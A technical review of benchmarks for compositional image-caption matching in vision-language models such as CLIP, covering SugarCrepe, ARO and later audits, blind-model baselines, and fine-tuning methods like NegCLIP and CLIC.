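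Some failures occur in captions too short for dilution to matter. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one false detail to a correct description. For a photo of elephants near a log, "elephants" might become "elephants away from the log". CLIP preferred the correct, shorter description only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the false detail was a relation, it preferred the correct description 27.8% of the time.

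The false relation makes up most of the longer caption, so it is hardly diluted. But the addition also mentions a log, which is in the picture, and this may raise CLIP's score more than "away from" lowers it. A model that matched the parts of a caption without regard to how they fit together would behave this way. A preference for longer captions may also contribute, since CLIP scored the false description higher in about 60% of cases even when the added detail was a wrong object. Kargi and colleagues trained a version of CLIP to distinguish individual parts of captions from altered ones, which raised its score from 34.0% to 76.4%. This version was still a dual encoder, so the error is avoidable with that design.

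### Binding in long captions

SCoDA never swaps primitives, and Gandhi and colleagues also discard replacements that already appear in the photo's scene graph. A model can therefore reject a green sofa just because it detects nothing green, so a model with no binding at all could get a perfect score and show no integration gap.

Qwen3-VL-8B's gap of 0.18% shows that it can still check individual parts when a caption has many of them, but not that it keeps track of how they belong together. CREPE's swapped captions test this, though too many are faulty for a score near chance to be good evidence of failure.

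A better test would swap colours or roles in SCoDA's captions and have people check the swapped captions. It would start with a short caption and lengthen it in two ways, once with filler and once with the same number of words about other objects in the photo. If accuracy fell equally, length alone could explain the drop. If it fell more with the extra objects, that would suggest that the model matches properties to objects less reliably as the number of objects grows.

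## SugarCrepe: tests that can be passed without the image

Some of CREPE's supposedly false captions are true of the photo, which makes the test unfairly hard. Many others make it too easy, because anyone can reject them without seeing the photo. To measure this second problem, Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions to two text-only models. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Each picks the caption it scores highest.

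Hsieh and colleagues compared text-only models with 17 versions of CLIP on ten tasks from three benchmarks: CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList. The false captions in ARO swap two words or shuffle the sentence, while those in VL-CheckList replace one object, attribute or relation.

| Task | Chance | Better blind model | Best of 17 CLIPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced atoms | 16.7% | 43.7% | 27.6% |
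| CREPE, swapped atoms | 16.7% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negated captions | 16.7% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 20% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50% | 74.0% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 85.7% | 77.0% |

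A blind model, given only the captions, had the highest score on nine of the ten tasks because the benchmarks include incorrect captions that are nonsensical or ungrammatical. ARO has "the grass is eating the horse", VL-CheckList has "empty zebras", and one CREPE caption begins "right has word another word". The exception is the VL-CheckList task on objects, which CLIP can do by detecting that something in the caption is missing from the photo.

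Ordinary language models can reject the shuffled captions even more easily. Lin and colleagues found that OPT, a text-only model, picked the right caption for 97.9% of ARO's COCO photos. BLIP, which can caption images, scored 99.4% with the photos. When Lin and colleagues divided each caption's probability by its probability without the photo, BLIP's score fell to 32.4%, against 20% for guessing. This correction goes too far, because it favours rare sentences and shuffled ones are extremely rare. Still, BLIP's 99.4% is no evidence that it uses word order to match captions to photos, because a model without the photos does almost as well.

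### Writing false captions that sound true

SugarCrepe uses photos from COCO, a collection captioned by people. Each item has one photo, one true caption and one false one, so chance accuracy is 50%. Hsieh and colleagues made the false captions in three stages.

1. **Writing.** ChatGPT alters the true caption, with instructions to keep it fluent and logical and with worked examples to follow. To replace an object, it lists the nouns, picks one, proposes a substitute and rewrites the sentence. Hsieh and colleagues turned up the randomness only for proposing substitutes, which gives varied words without risking the grammar. For a swap, ChatGPT first has to say whether the caption contains two things that could sensibly change places.
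2. **Checking.** People compare the new captions with the photos and discard any that are still true. If the caption has a man and a child on a sofa, for example, changing "child" to "girl" may not make it false.
3. **Balancing.** A program discards items until Vera and the grammar model can no longer tell which caption is true.

For the balancing, the program calculates two gaps for each item, where V is Vera's score and G is the grammar model's:

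g₁ = V(true caption) − V(false caption)
g₂ = G(true caption) − G(false caption)

Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item can be plotted as a point in a square. The program divides the square into 100 × 100 cells and pairs each cell with its mirror image on the opposite side of the centre. For example, the cell around (0.31, 0.05) is paired with the one around (−0.31, −0.05). If 30 items fall in the first cell and 12 in the second, the program keeps a random 12 from the first and all 12 from the second. Among the remaining items, any given pair of gaps favours the true caption as often as the false one.

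Balancing plausibility and grammar separately would also bring each blind model down to 50%, but it might still be possible to predict the answer by combining the two scores. Mirroring the pairs of gaps prevents this, apart from small differences within a cell. In the finished test, both blind models score between 49% and 50% on every type of item.

Even before the balancing, ChatGPT's captions were better than the older method's. For a photo of a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the older method's caption described the fence as standing behind the woman, while ChatGPT's described the elephant as behind the fence, looking at the woman. A human judge compared 100 swapped captions from each method and found that ChatGPT's made more sense in 68 cases and the older method's in 4, with 28 ties.

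Hsieh and colleagues left out false captions made by shuffling words or adding negation. Shuffled sentences almost never sound natural, and the word "no" or "not" shows which caption is false.

### CLIP's results by type

The finished test has 7,512 items of seven types. The examples below are shortened from those that Hsieh and colleagues gave ChatGPT. The last column shows the highest score that any of the 17 CLIP models got on each type, so the scores don't all come from the same model.

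| Type | Example of the change | Items | People | Best CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | a man making pizzas → a woman making pizzas | 1,652 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Replaced attribute | a blue bike → a red bike | 788 | 99% | 88.1% |
| Replaced relation | a table near the kitchen → far from the kitchen | 1,406 | 97% | 74.8% |
| Swapped objects | a cat on a laptop next to a person → on a person next to a laptop | 246 | 99% | 67.5% |
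| Swapped attributes | a pink shirt and a blue umbrella → a blue shirt and a pink umbrella | 666 | 100% | 74.9% |
| Added object | an elephant → an elephant and a squirrel | 2,062 | 99% | 93.1% |
| Added attribute | three people on horses → three elderly people on horses | 692 | 99% | 86.1% |

The best models are close to people on replaced objects. On the two kinds of swap, the 17 models score 25 to 50 points below people. (Hsieh and colleagues give the smallest difference as 27 points, but their own table has one of 25.)

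Scaling up models and their training data improves accuracy much less on swaps than on replacements. In one family of models, the training data grew from 13 million to 13 billion image-text pairs, and the largest version also had a bigger network. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 95.5% on replaced objects, but only from 50.8% to 65.0% on swapped objects.

A model that recognised parts without binding them would produce much the same pattern, because everything mentioned in a swapped caption is in the photo. Captions with a replaced relation are hard for a similar reason, since the table and the kitchen are both still in the photo.

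At least one newer dual encoder still has this weakness. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) introduces C2LIP, which has the highest scores in the paper's comparison on replaced objects, added objects and swapped attributes, but lags behind other models on replaced relations and swapped objects.

Generative models score much higher overall. The four that Gandhi and colleagues tested averaged between 91.3% and 94.7%. These averages don't show how well the models handle swaps, which make up only 912 of the 7,512 items.

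### The clues that remained

Hsieh and colleagues warned that they had removed only two kinds of clue and that others might remain. In June 2025, Udandarao and colleagues published an audit of 17 benchmarks showing that others did remain.

The auditors used two kinds of blind model. The language model LLaMA-2-13B chose the caption with the higher log-probability, either summed over all tokens or averaged per token. The second model was an image captioner trained on 1.28 billion image-text samples from the web and then on COCO. The auditors withheld the photos and compared the average log-probabilities it gave the two captions.

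| Type | CLIP ViT-B/32 | LLaMA, total | LLaMA, average | Blind captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.8% |
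| Added attribute | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.3% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The blind captioner averages 82.4% across the seven types, against 72.9% for one of the smaller CLIP models. The largest CLIP model that Hsieh and colleagues tested nearly matches the captioner, at 81.9%.

Much of the captioner's lead comes from the added phrases. On the other five types, the captioner averages 76.0% and CLIP averages 73.1%. Before the captioner was trained on COCO, it averaged 71.3% on those five, slightly below CLIP.

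Length is an obvious clue when the false caption is the true one with something added. Suppose a true caption has ten words and a total log-probability of −30, an average of −3.0 per word. Adding "and a squirrel" might contribute −1 for "and", −1 for "a" and −5 for "squirrel". The total falls to −37, so the true caption scores higher by total. But the average rises to −2.85 because "and" and "a" are easy to predict, so the false caption scores higher by average.

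This would explain why LLaMA's score on added objects falls from 92.0% to 16.3% when the auditors switch from totals to averages. A score that far below 50% also points to the correct caption, since always choosing the one LLaMA rejects would be right 83.7% of the time.

Length can't be the only explanation, however, because the captioner scored 97.8% on added objects using averages. Udandarao and colleagues say it succeeded because the false captions are less plausible, but this doesn't explain why LLaMA, also using averages, so often preferred those captions.

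The other main clue is style, because people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. A model that has learned the style of COCO captions therefore has an advantage. Training on COCO raised the captioner's average from 79.0% to 82.4%, and its score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%. If that training included the test's own true captions, some of the gain would come from having seen them before.

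The captioner's design comes from *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), where a version given the photos scored nearly perfectly on added phrases. Its only errors came from typos in the true captions, such as "toliet" for "toilet". Given the audit, this score is weak evidence that the model used the photos to determine whether the added objects were present.

### Why balancing against known models fails

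The balancing made the test unsolvable for the two models that Hsieh and colleagues used, but not for others. In the audit, their grammar model averaged 52.7%. Two other classifiers from the same family, trained to recognise paraphrases and duplicate questions, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and Flan-T5-XL, a general language model, averaged 79.5%.

The differences were largest on added objects, where the grammar model scored 46.2% and the other three scored between 88.5% and 97.2%. The program had removed differences in plausibility and grammar as measured by two models, so the difference in length remained.

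Other benchmarks have similar problems. On VL-CheckList, the best blind model in the audit averaged 79.2%, compared with 71.6% for CLIP. The blind model's lead was largest on relations, where it scored 87.8% to CLIP's 64.1%, but CLIP did better on objects.

On VALSE, which tests linguistic phenomena such as plurals, counting and pronouns, LLaMA averaged 65.4% and CLIP 64.0%. LLaMA scored up to 88.6% on captions that swap who does what to whom, compared with 68.6% for CLIP. On counting small numbers of things, no blind model scored above 51.0%, while CLIP scored 62.5%. A language model can spot a swapped caption because dogs chase balls more often than balls chase dogs, but it would need the image to count the dogs.

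### Does CLIP use the clues?

A model that could pass a test from the captions alone may still use the image. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made this argument about natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset, a model that saw only part of the input was right 70% of the time, while one that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time.

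Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether the second model relied on the same clues by taking examples that a simple model had answered correctly, mostly from such clues, and rewriting the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the second sentence says a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence contradicts this by saying she is walking an ox in a green field. The new one says the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the second sentence true.

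A model that used only the second sentence would keep giving the old answer and get every edited example wrong. The model given both sentences got about 73% right. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the answer changed from "neither" to "implies".

A study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full input may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. A high blind score is therefore a reason to check whether a particular model relies on them.

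CLIP's results suggest that it makes little use of these clues. Always choosing the shorter caption would solve nearly every item with an added phrase, but the CLIP model in the audit got only 68.2% on added attributes. In the experiment by Kargi and colleagues, CLIP tended to prefer the longer caption. On replaced objects, it scored 19 points higher than the blind captioner, so it must have used the photos. On ARO's shuffled captions, where OPT got 98% without the photos, none of the 17 CLIP models got above 53%.

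Clues that favour the true caption can't explain why CLIP got only 61.4% on swapped objects, even if it used them a little. The audit does weaken claims of success, especially for models trained on false captions like those in the test, since these models may have learned to spot the clues.

Some clues do favour the false caption. *The Gate Always Closes* (Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B by comparing the likelihood it gave to each caption. The model scored 85.3% on swapped attributes but 47.0% on added objects, slightly below chance. A model that can detect swapped attributes should also be able to detect an object that isn't in the image. The low score more likely comes from the scoring rule, as it did for LLaMA, though Farazi and colleagues did not set out to test this.

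### Do generative models use them?

Text clues are a more serious concern for generative models, because these contain language models that can estimate how likely a sentence is from its text alone. In the same experiment, LLaVA scored 77.6% on swapped objects, only three points above the blind captioner, so that score alone is weak evidence of binding.

A better check is to run the same model with and without the photo. Lin and colleagues did this for BLIP by replacing the photos with random noise. The last column shows the results after the same correction as on ARO.

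| SugarCrepe items | BLIP, noise | BLIP, photos | Photos, corrected for text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| Swapped | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| Added | 70.9% | 91.0% | 85.9% |

BLIP scores well above chance using the text alone, but adding the photos removes 61% to 72% of the remaining errors. Its score on swaps is still 85.5% after the correction, whereas the same correction lowered the ARO score from 99.4% to 32.4%. BLIP therefore seems to have some real ability to tell who is where or which colour belongs to what, and SugarCrepe, despite its faults, is a much better test of this than ARO.

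There is also indirect evidence for newer models. Gandhi and colleagues balanced SCoDA's captions so that three text-only models scored 48–50%. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 89.6% with full captions, so clues that those three models can detect don't explain its score. But SCoDA contains no swaps, so it provides little evidence about binding.

### What the auditors recommend

Udandarao and colleagues make four recommendations for future tests. The first is to take true and false captions from the same source, for example by having people write both. This would remove differences in style, which filtering can only reduce. False captions that add something to the true ones would still be longer.

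They also suggest using several true and false captions per photo. More false captions lower the chance level, but a blind model can still score well. OPT gets 98% on ARO's word-order tasks, which have four false captions for each true one. Extra true captions are more useful if they vary in length and wording, because a blind model then can't rely on one typical style.

The third recommendation is to match several captions to several images at once, as Winoground's group score requires. A blind model scores a caption the same whatever the image shows, so it picks the same caption for both images in a pair and gets one wrong. Of the four recommendations, this one deals most directly with clues in the captions.

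Finally, they advise against relying on a single model to filter out easy items, and recommend careful selection by hand. SugarCrepe used two models for this, and SCoDA used five. For SCoDA, Gandhi and colleagues first used two language models to discard false captions whose probability differed too much from that of the true one, then balanced the rest with three other models. Balancing removed 55% to 73% of the questions for their test of recognition and integration. True and false captions in SCoDA also have similar lengths, which closes SugarCrepe's largest loophole. But a new blind model could still use a clue that these five models don't detect.

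*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes searching for clues without specifying them in advance. Designers train a blind model on the text and answers from part of the test, score it on the rest, and repeat until they have scored every question. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, this training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. After the designers removed the most predictable questions, the score of a fine-tuned vision-language model tested without visual input fell from 44.7% to 32.0%. On SugarCrepe, a blind model trained this way would presumably learn quickly that the longer caption is usually false.

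Testing the strongest model without the images is simpler and shows whether that model benefits from the clues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual tasks, reports this test for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts at each task without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times, which suggests lucky guesses more than reliable clues.

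Matching in both directions protects against clues in the captions, but it needs a second image for each item, and images can also contain clues. Some tests pair a real photo with a generated false image. Udandarao and colleagues point out that a model may be able to tell the two apart just by recognising which is artificial.

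## NegCLIP: whether training on false captions teaches composition

CLIP's ordinary training rarely requires it to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". If that is why it confuses such captions, extra training that includes the false ones should help. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* and called the resulting model NegCLIP. Its scores rose by up to 40 points, but later tests cast doubt on what it and similar models had learned.

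To measure the problem, they first built ARO ("Attribution, Relation and Order"), which has more than 50,000 items. In 23,937 of them, the false caption swaps two objects, like the horse and the grass. In another 28,748, it swaps two attributes, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". Chance accuracy is 50% on both types. The remaining items use captions from COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photos. The model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%.

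CLIP scored 62% on attributes and BLIP scored 88%. BLIP scored lower on relations, averaging 66% on spatial ones and 56% on verbs. FLAVA scored only 25% on relations, which means it scored the reversed caption higher about three times out of four.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a model can do well on standard retrieval tests using little more than a "bag of words", a record of which words a text contains but not their order. In these tests, the model searches a collection for the caption that goes with a photo, or the photo that goes with a caption. Scrambling the words of every caption lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, as did cutting the photos into nine tiles and rearranging them. CLIP is trained on essentially the same matching task, which does little to make a model learn word order.

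The experiment shows that matching images to captions doesn't require word order. CLIP doesn't ignore word order completely, since it picked the unscrambled COCO caption 46% of the time, well above chance. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) further limits the claim to comparisons between text and images.

### Adding false captions to the batch

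NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on COCO. Each batch is built up as follows:

1. A program makes a false version of each caption by exchanging two words or phrases of the same kind. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
2. For each photo, the program picks one of the three most similar photos in the collection, as measured by CLIP, and adds it with its true and false captions.
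3. The model scores every photo against every caption, true or false.

Training then minimises this loss for each photo i:

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ exp(fᵢⱼ)) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the photo's scaled score with true caption j, and fᵢⱼ is its score with false caption j. Ordinary CLIP training uses only the first sum. Suppose a photo scores 10 with its own caption and 0 with 99 other true captions. The probability of its own caption is then 99.6%, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn. If the batch also contains a swapped caption that scores 10 and 99 other false captions that score 0, the probability falls to 49.8%. The model can raise it above 50% only by scoring the true caption higher than the swapped one.

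With NegCLIP, accuracy on ARO rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes, from 46% to 86% on scrambled COCO captions and from 59% to 91% on scrambled Flickr30k captions. But Hsieh and colleagues tested blind models, which don't see the photos, and one of them scored higher than NegCLIP on attributes.

### The gains on SugarCrepe

Some of NegCLIP's improvement could come from more training on COCO. Hsieh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a control model on COCO without false captions. They also trained new versions of NegCLIP, each with one kind of false caption, and tested them on SugarCrepe and on false captions made by the older methods of ARO and CREPE. Chance accuracy is 50% on all of these tests.

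| Model | Old: replaced | Old: swapped | Old: negated | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.7% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| Control | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| Trained on replacements | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| Trained on swaps | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
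| Trained on negations | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The version trained on replacements scored almost as well as people on old-style replacements, but it beat the control by only 3.5 points on SugarCrepe's replacements. No version beat its control by more than 10 points on any part of SugarCrepe, and the best score on swaps was 23 points below the human score. Scores rose by up to 15 points over the original CLIP, but the control made most of that gain too.

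The version trained on negations is the clearest case of a learned shortcut. It scored 99.5% on negated captions but did no better than the control on anything in the table that lacked negation. It had probably learned that a caption containing "no" or "not" is false. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on artificial negations also made some models start to match text with unrelated images.

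Training on swaps had a more mixed result. The gain over the control was 25.7 points on old-style swaps but 5.4 on SugarCrepe's, so most of the improvement depended on the old format. The remaining 5.4 points can't come from the kind of nonsense or bad grammar that SugarCrepe filters out, but they could reflect either slightly better binding or clues that SugarCrepe missed.

### Rejecting captions that are true

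Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is false. A model can therefore do well by detecting alterations, without working out whether they change the meaning. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with hard positives, which are small rewordings that keep the meaning. For "cutting board next to pan", the rewording is "cutting board near pan" and the false caption is "cutting board far from pan". A model passes if it scores both true captions above the false one. The false caption comes last in two of the six possible orders, so chance is 33.3%.

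The table gives results for replaced words. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often a model ranked only one of the true captions above the false one. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP trained on false captions with replaced words, and DAC-LLM also uses extra captions from a language model.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Both beat it | Only the original | Only the rewording |
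|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 32.1% | 7.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 38.7% | 1.4% |
| Kamath and colleagues, false captions only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues, false captions and rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% |

DAC-LLM scores high on the usual test (87.6%), but it accepts both true captions, the original and its rewording, only 48.9% of the time, about as often as CLIP. It rejects only the rewording in 38.7% of cases and only the original in 1.4%, whereas random errors would make these rates about equal. Its average score for a rewording (0.131) is slightly lower than for a false caption (0.134). These results are strong evidence that it learned to detect alterations.

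NegCLIP has a milder form of the problem and still accepts both true captions more often than CLIP does. It also does better on swaps, where the rewording reverses the order of two phrases, as in "the open door and the crouched cat". It accepts both true captions in 56.7% of swaps, compared with 49.6% for CLIP. It rejects the rewording alone in 14.2% and the original alone in 12.2%, so it hardly favours the original. But this is only weakly reassuring, because both captions follow the same pattern and there is little to show which one was altered.

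*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to 4,757 SugarCrepe items with replacements or swaps. A language model wrote a second true caption for each photo, and two experts corrected the results. These rewordings are freer. For example, "A tractor and two boats beside the water" becomes "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water".

NegCLIP beat CLIP on four of the five types of item. It scored 55.3% to CLIP's 45.2% on swapped objects, and 58.0% to 45.2% on swapped attributes. On replaced relations, it scored four points below CLIP, though it had scored four points above CLIP on SugarCrepe. A tendency to reject altered captions would not easily explain the gains on swaps, but this comparison has no control trained on COCO, the source of the test's photos. Dumpala and colleagues write that SVLC also improved on CLIP, but it did worse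 than CLIP on four of the five types when matching captions to photos.

### Training on true rewordings

One remedy is to also train on altered captions that are still true. Kamath and colleagues had a language model reword 591,753 COCO captions, then trained CLIP on the rewordings and on false captions. As the last two rows of the table show, this model rejected fewer true rewordings than one trained on false captions alone, but its accuracy on the usual test fell by five points.

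Each model also handled rewording better when it was the kind used in its training. A model trained only on true and false captions made by swaps accepted both true captions on 51.6% of the replacement items, compared with 59.0% for a model trained on replacements. On the swap items, the swap-trained model scored 61.9% and the replacement-trained model 55.6%. A model that had learned to compare meanings should have done better on the kind of change it wasn't trained on.

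*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) uses a more efficient method called CLIC, which joins two unrelated photos into one picture. If the photos' captions are "A black dog sleeps on a sofa" and "A red bus waits at a stop", joining the sentences in either order gives two true captions for the picture. Swapping "black" and "red" gives a false caption with the same words. Two more true captions come from other sentences about the photos, so each picture has four true captions and one false one.

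CLIC trains only the text network. It raises the score of each true caption above the false one's and pulls together the vectors of the two captions that differ only in sentence order. Every second step uses ordinary CLIP training on single photos to keep the model from specialising too much in joined photos.

Peleg and colleagues compared several methods on CLIP models of the same size. ImageNet, a test of recognising the main object in a photo, shows how much general ability each model kept.

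| Model | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe++: replaced | SugarCrepe++: swapped | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 62.7% | 69.5% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 43.4% | 54.8% |
| CLIC | 84.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 61.5% | 62.3% |

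CLIC has the best scores on SugarCrepe++. This version was trained on photos from Reddit, so familiarity with COCO can't explain those scores. When Peleg and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, the false caption alone improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. The gain on SugarCrepe++ came from the extra true captions and the rule about sentence order. CLIC seems to have taught CLIP something about which changes to a caption matter, but CLIP's group score on Winoground rose only from 8.7% to 10.7%, and even the best model trained with CLIC reached only 15.2%, which is below chance.

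### Other ways to remove the shortcut

Another option is to give each false caption its own image. An altered caption is then true of one image and false of another, so a model can't pick the right caption just by detecting the alteration. TripletCLIP, which uses generated images, scored higher than CLIP on replacements in SugarCrepe++ but lower on swaps, and it lost 8.5 points on ImageNet. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *VITRIX-CLIPIN*, use about four million examples from a dataset made for training image-editing models. Each example has a picture before and after a small edit, with a caption for each picture. They report substantial gains on MMVP, a test built from pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse.

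*No Hard Negatives Required* trains its model, C2LIP, without false captions. The model learns to match photos with short phrases from their captions, such as "a red couch". Many photos contain a couch and something red, so recognising the two separately is often not enough to pick the right one. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++, with a modest drop in performance on ImageNet.

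*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* attributes the failures more to comparing a single image vector with a single caption vector than to training. It tests models on CLEVR scenes in which two objects swap a property. Earlier training methods did not reliably carry over to these scenes, and the original CLIP's group score was 1.4%. The researchers then cut each image into many overlapping crops, split the caption into phrases such as "black cat", found the best-matching crop for each phrase and for the full caption, and averaged the scores of those matches. With no retraining, CLIP's group score rose to 24.9% overall and from 1.5% to 76.5% on colours, but it stayed below 5% on sizes and on numbers of objects.

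This procedure does much of the binding for the model, because the phrase already joins the colour to the object and a good crop leaves out the other objects. Better evidence comes from training a small added network to link CLIP's features for image patches and words, while keeping CLIP itself fixed. This network also did substantially better on the CLEVR scenes, which suggests that the patch and word features contain information that is missing from the single vectors or hard to extract from them.

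### Reinforcement learning for generative models

*CR3* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trains generative models on 18,900 examples, each with two images and two captions. The model is asked to pick the image that matches a caption, pick the caption that matches an image, or say whether a caption fits. It generates eight answers to each question, writing out its reasoning before each one. A program gives each answer one point for a correct choice and one for the right format, and training makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely.

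| Model | Winoground text score, before and after | Image score, before and after | Group score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.8% → 66.8% | 10.8% → 32.8% | 9.0% → 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% → 75.1% | 30.7% → 40.0% | 28.1% → 35.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.0% → 47.5% | 8.3% → 27.5% | 2.3% → 12.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.5% → 72.0% | 25.3% → 45.0% | 19.8% → 36.8% |

The gains, averaged over Winoground and two similar tests, range from 9 to 18 points. The "over 19%" in the abstract is a relative increase. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data produced smaller gains.

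Most of the improvement on Winoground is in the image score, and two of the models started far below the 25% expected from guessing. That suggests they tended to choose an image by its position, first or second. Training with the images in random order could remove that tendency without teaching any composition. When Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B only on choosing images, its image score rose from 10.8% to 27.5%, barely above chance.

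Results on other kinds of tests are uneven. On a test of spatial relations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 73.8% to 80.9%, but the other three models gained between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gained 5.3 points on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. A shortcut for matching captions would not help much with those questions, but the training also rewards writing out reasoning before the answer, so the gain may come from that rather than from better composition.

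## CompoSET: changing one thing in the same scene

SugarCrepe changes only the caption. Winoground has two photos per item, but they usually show different places. A photo of a mug in some grass probably shows a lawn, while one of some grass in a mug may show a kitchen table. A model might match the photos to their captions by the setting, without working out what is inside what. Delisle and Perona released CompoSET in October 2026 to rule this out. Each item pairs a picture with a foil image of the same scene in which, as far as they could manage, only one thing has changed.

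A pixel counts as changed if any of its colour values differs by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. About 97% of pixels differ between paired images in Winoground and four other tests, compared with 8% in CompoSET. Pixel counts can exaggerate differences, since two photos of the same mug from slightly different angles would also differ in most pixels. CLIP's image vectors are a better measure of how alike two images are. The cosine similarity between the two images in a CompoSET item averages 0.986, compared with 0.609 between two unrelated CompoSET scenes, a gap of 0.38. On Winoground the gap is only 0.17, so the CLIP vectors of the two photos in an item are not much more alike than those of two random photos.

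### Earlier tests with two images

*BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) extended SugarCrepe by giving each false caption its own image. An image generator made four candidate images for each false caption. People picked the best one or rejected them all, then removed items where the chosen image also fitted the original caption. That left 2,933 items, each with a COCO photo and a generated image. People answering individually got a group score of 86.8%, and CLIP got 49.1%.

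The second image exposed models that had relied on clues in the captions. CapPa, a captioning model, scored 90.6% on SugarCrepe, well above CLIP's 76.6%, but its group score on BiVLC was 42.0%, lower than CLIP's. NegCLIP's group score was 58.8%, slightly below the 61.0% of a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without false captions. Miranda and colleagues found that a model could not do well just by matching generated images to machine-written captions by their style.

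*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 items in Winoground's format, with generated images and captions that swap colour words. MMVP collects pairs of images that people easily tell apart but that CLIP encodes as similar vectors. NaturalBench also pairs separately collected images.

What's Up, introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), already keeps the scene fixed. Its 820 photos, taken with a camera on a tripod, show pairs of household objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. People chose the right caption out of four every time, while CLIP did little better than guessing.

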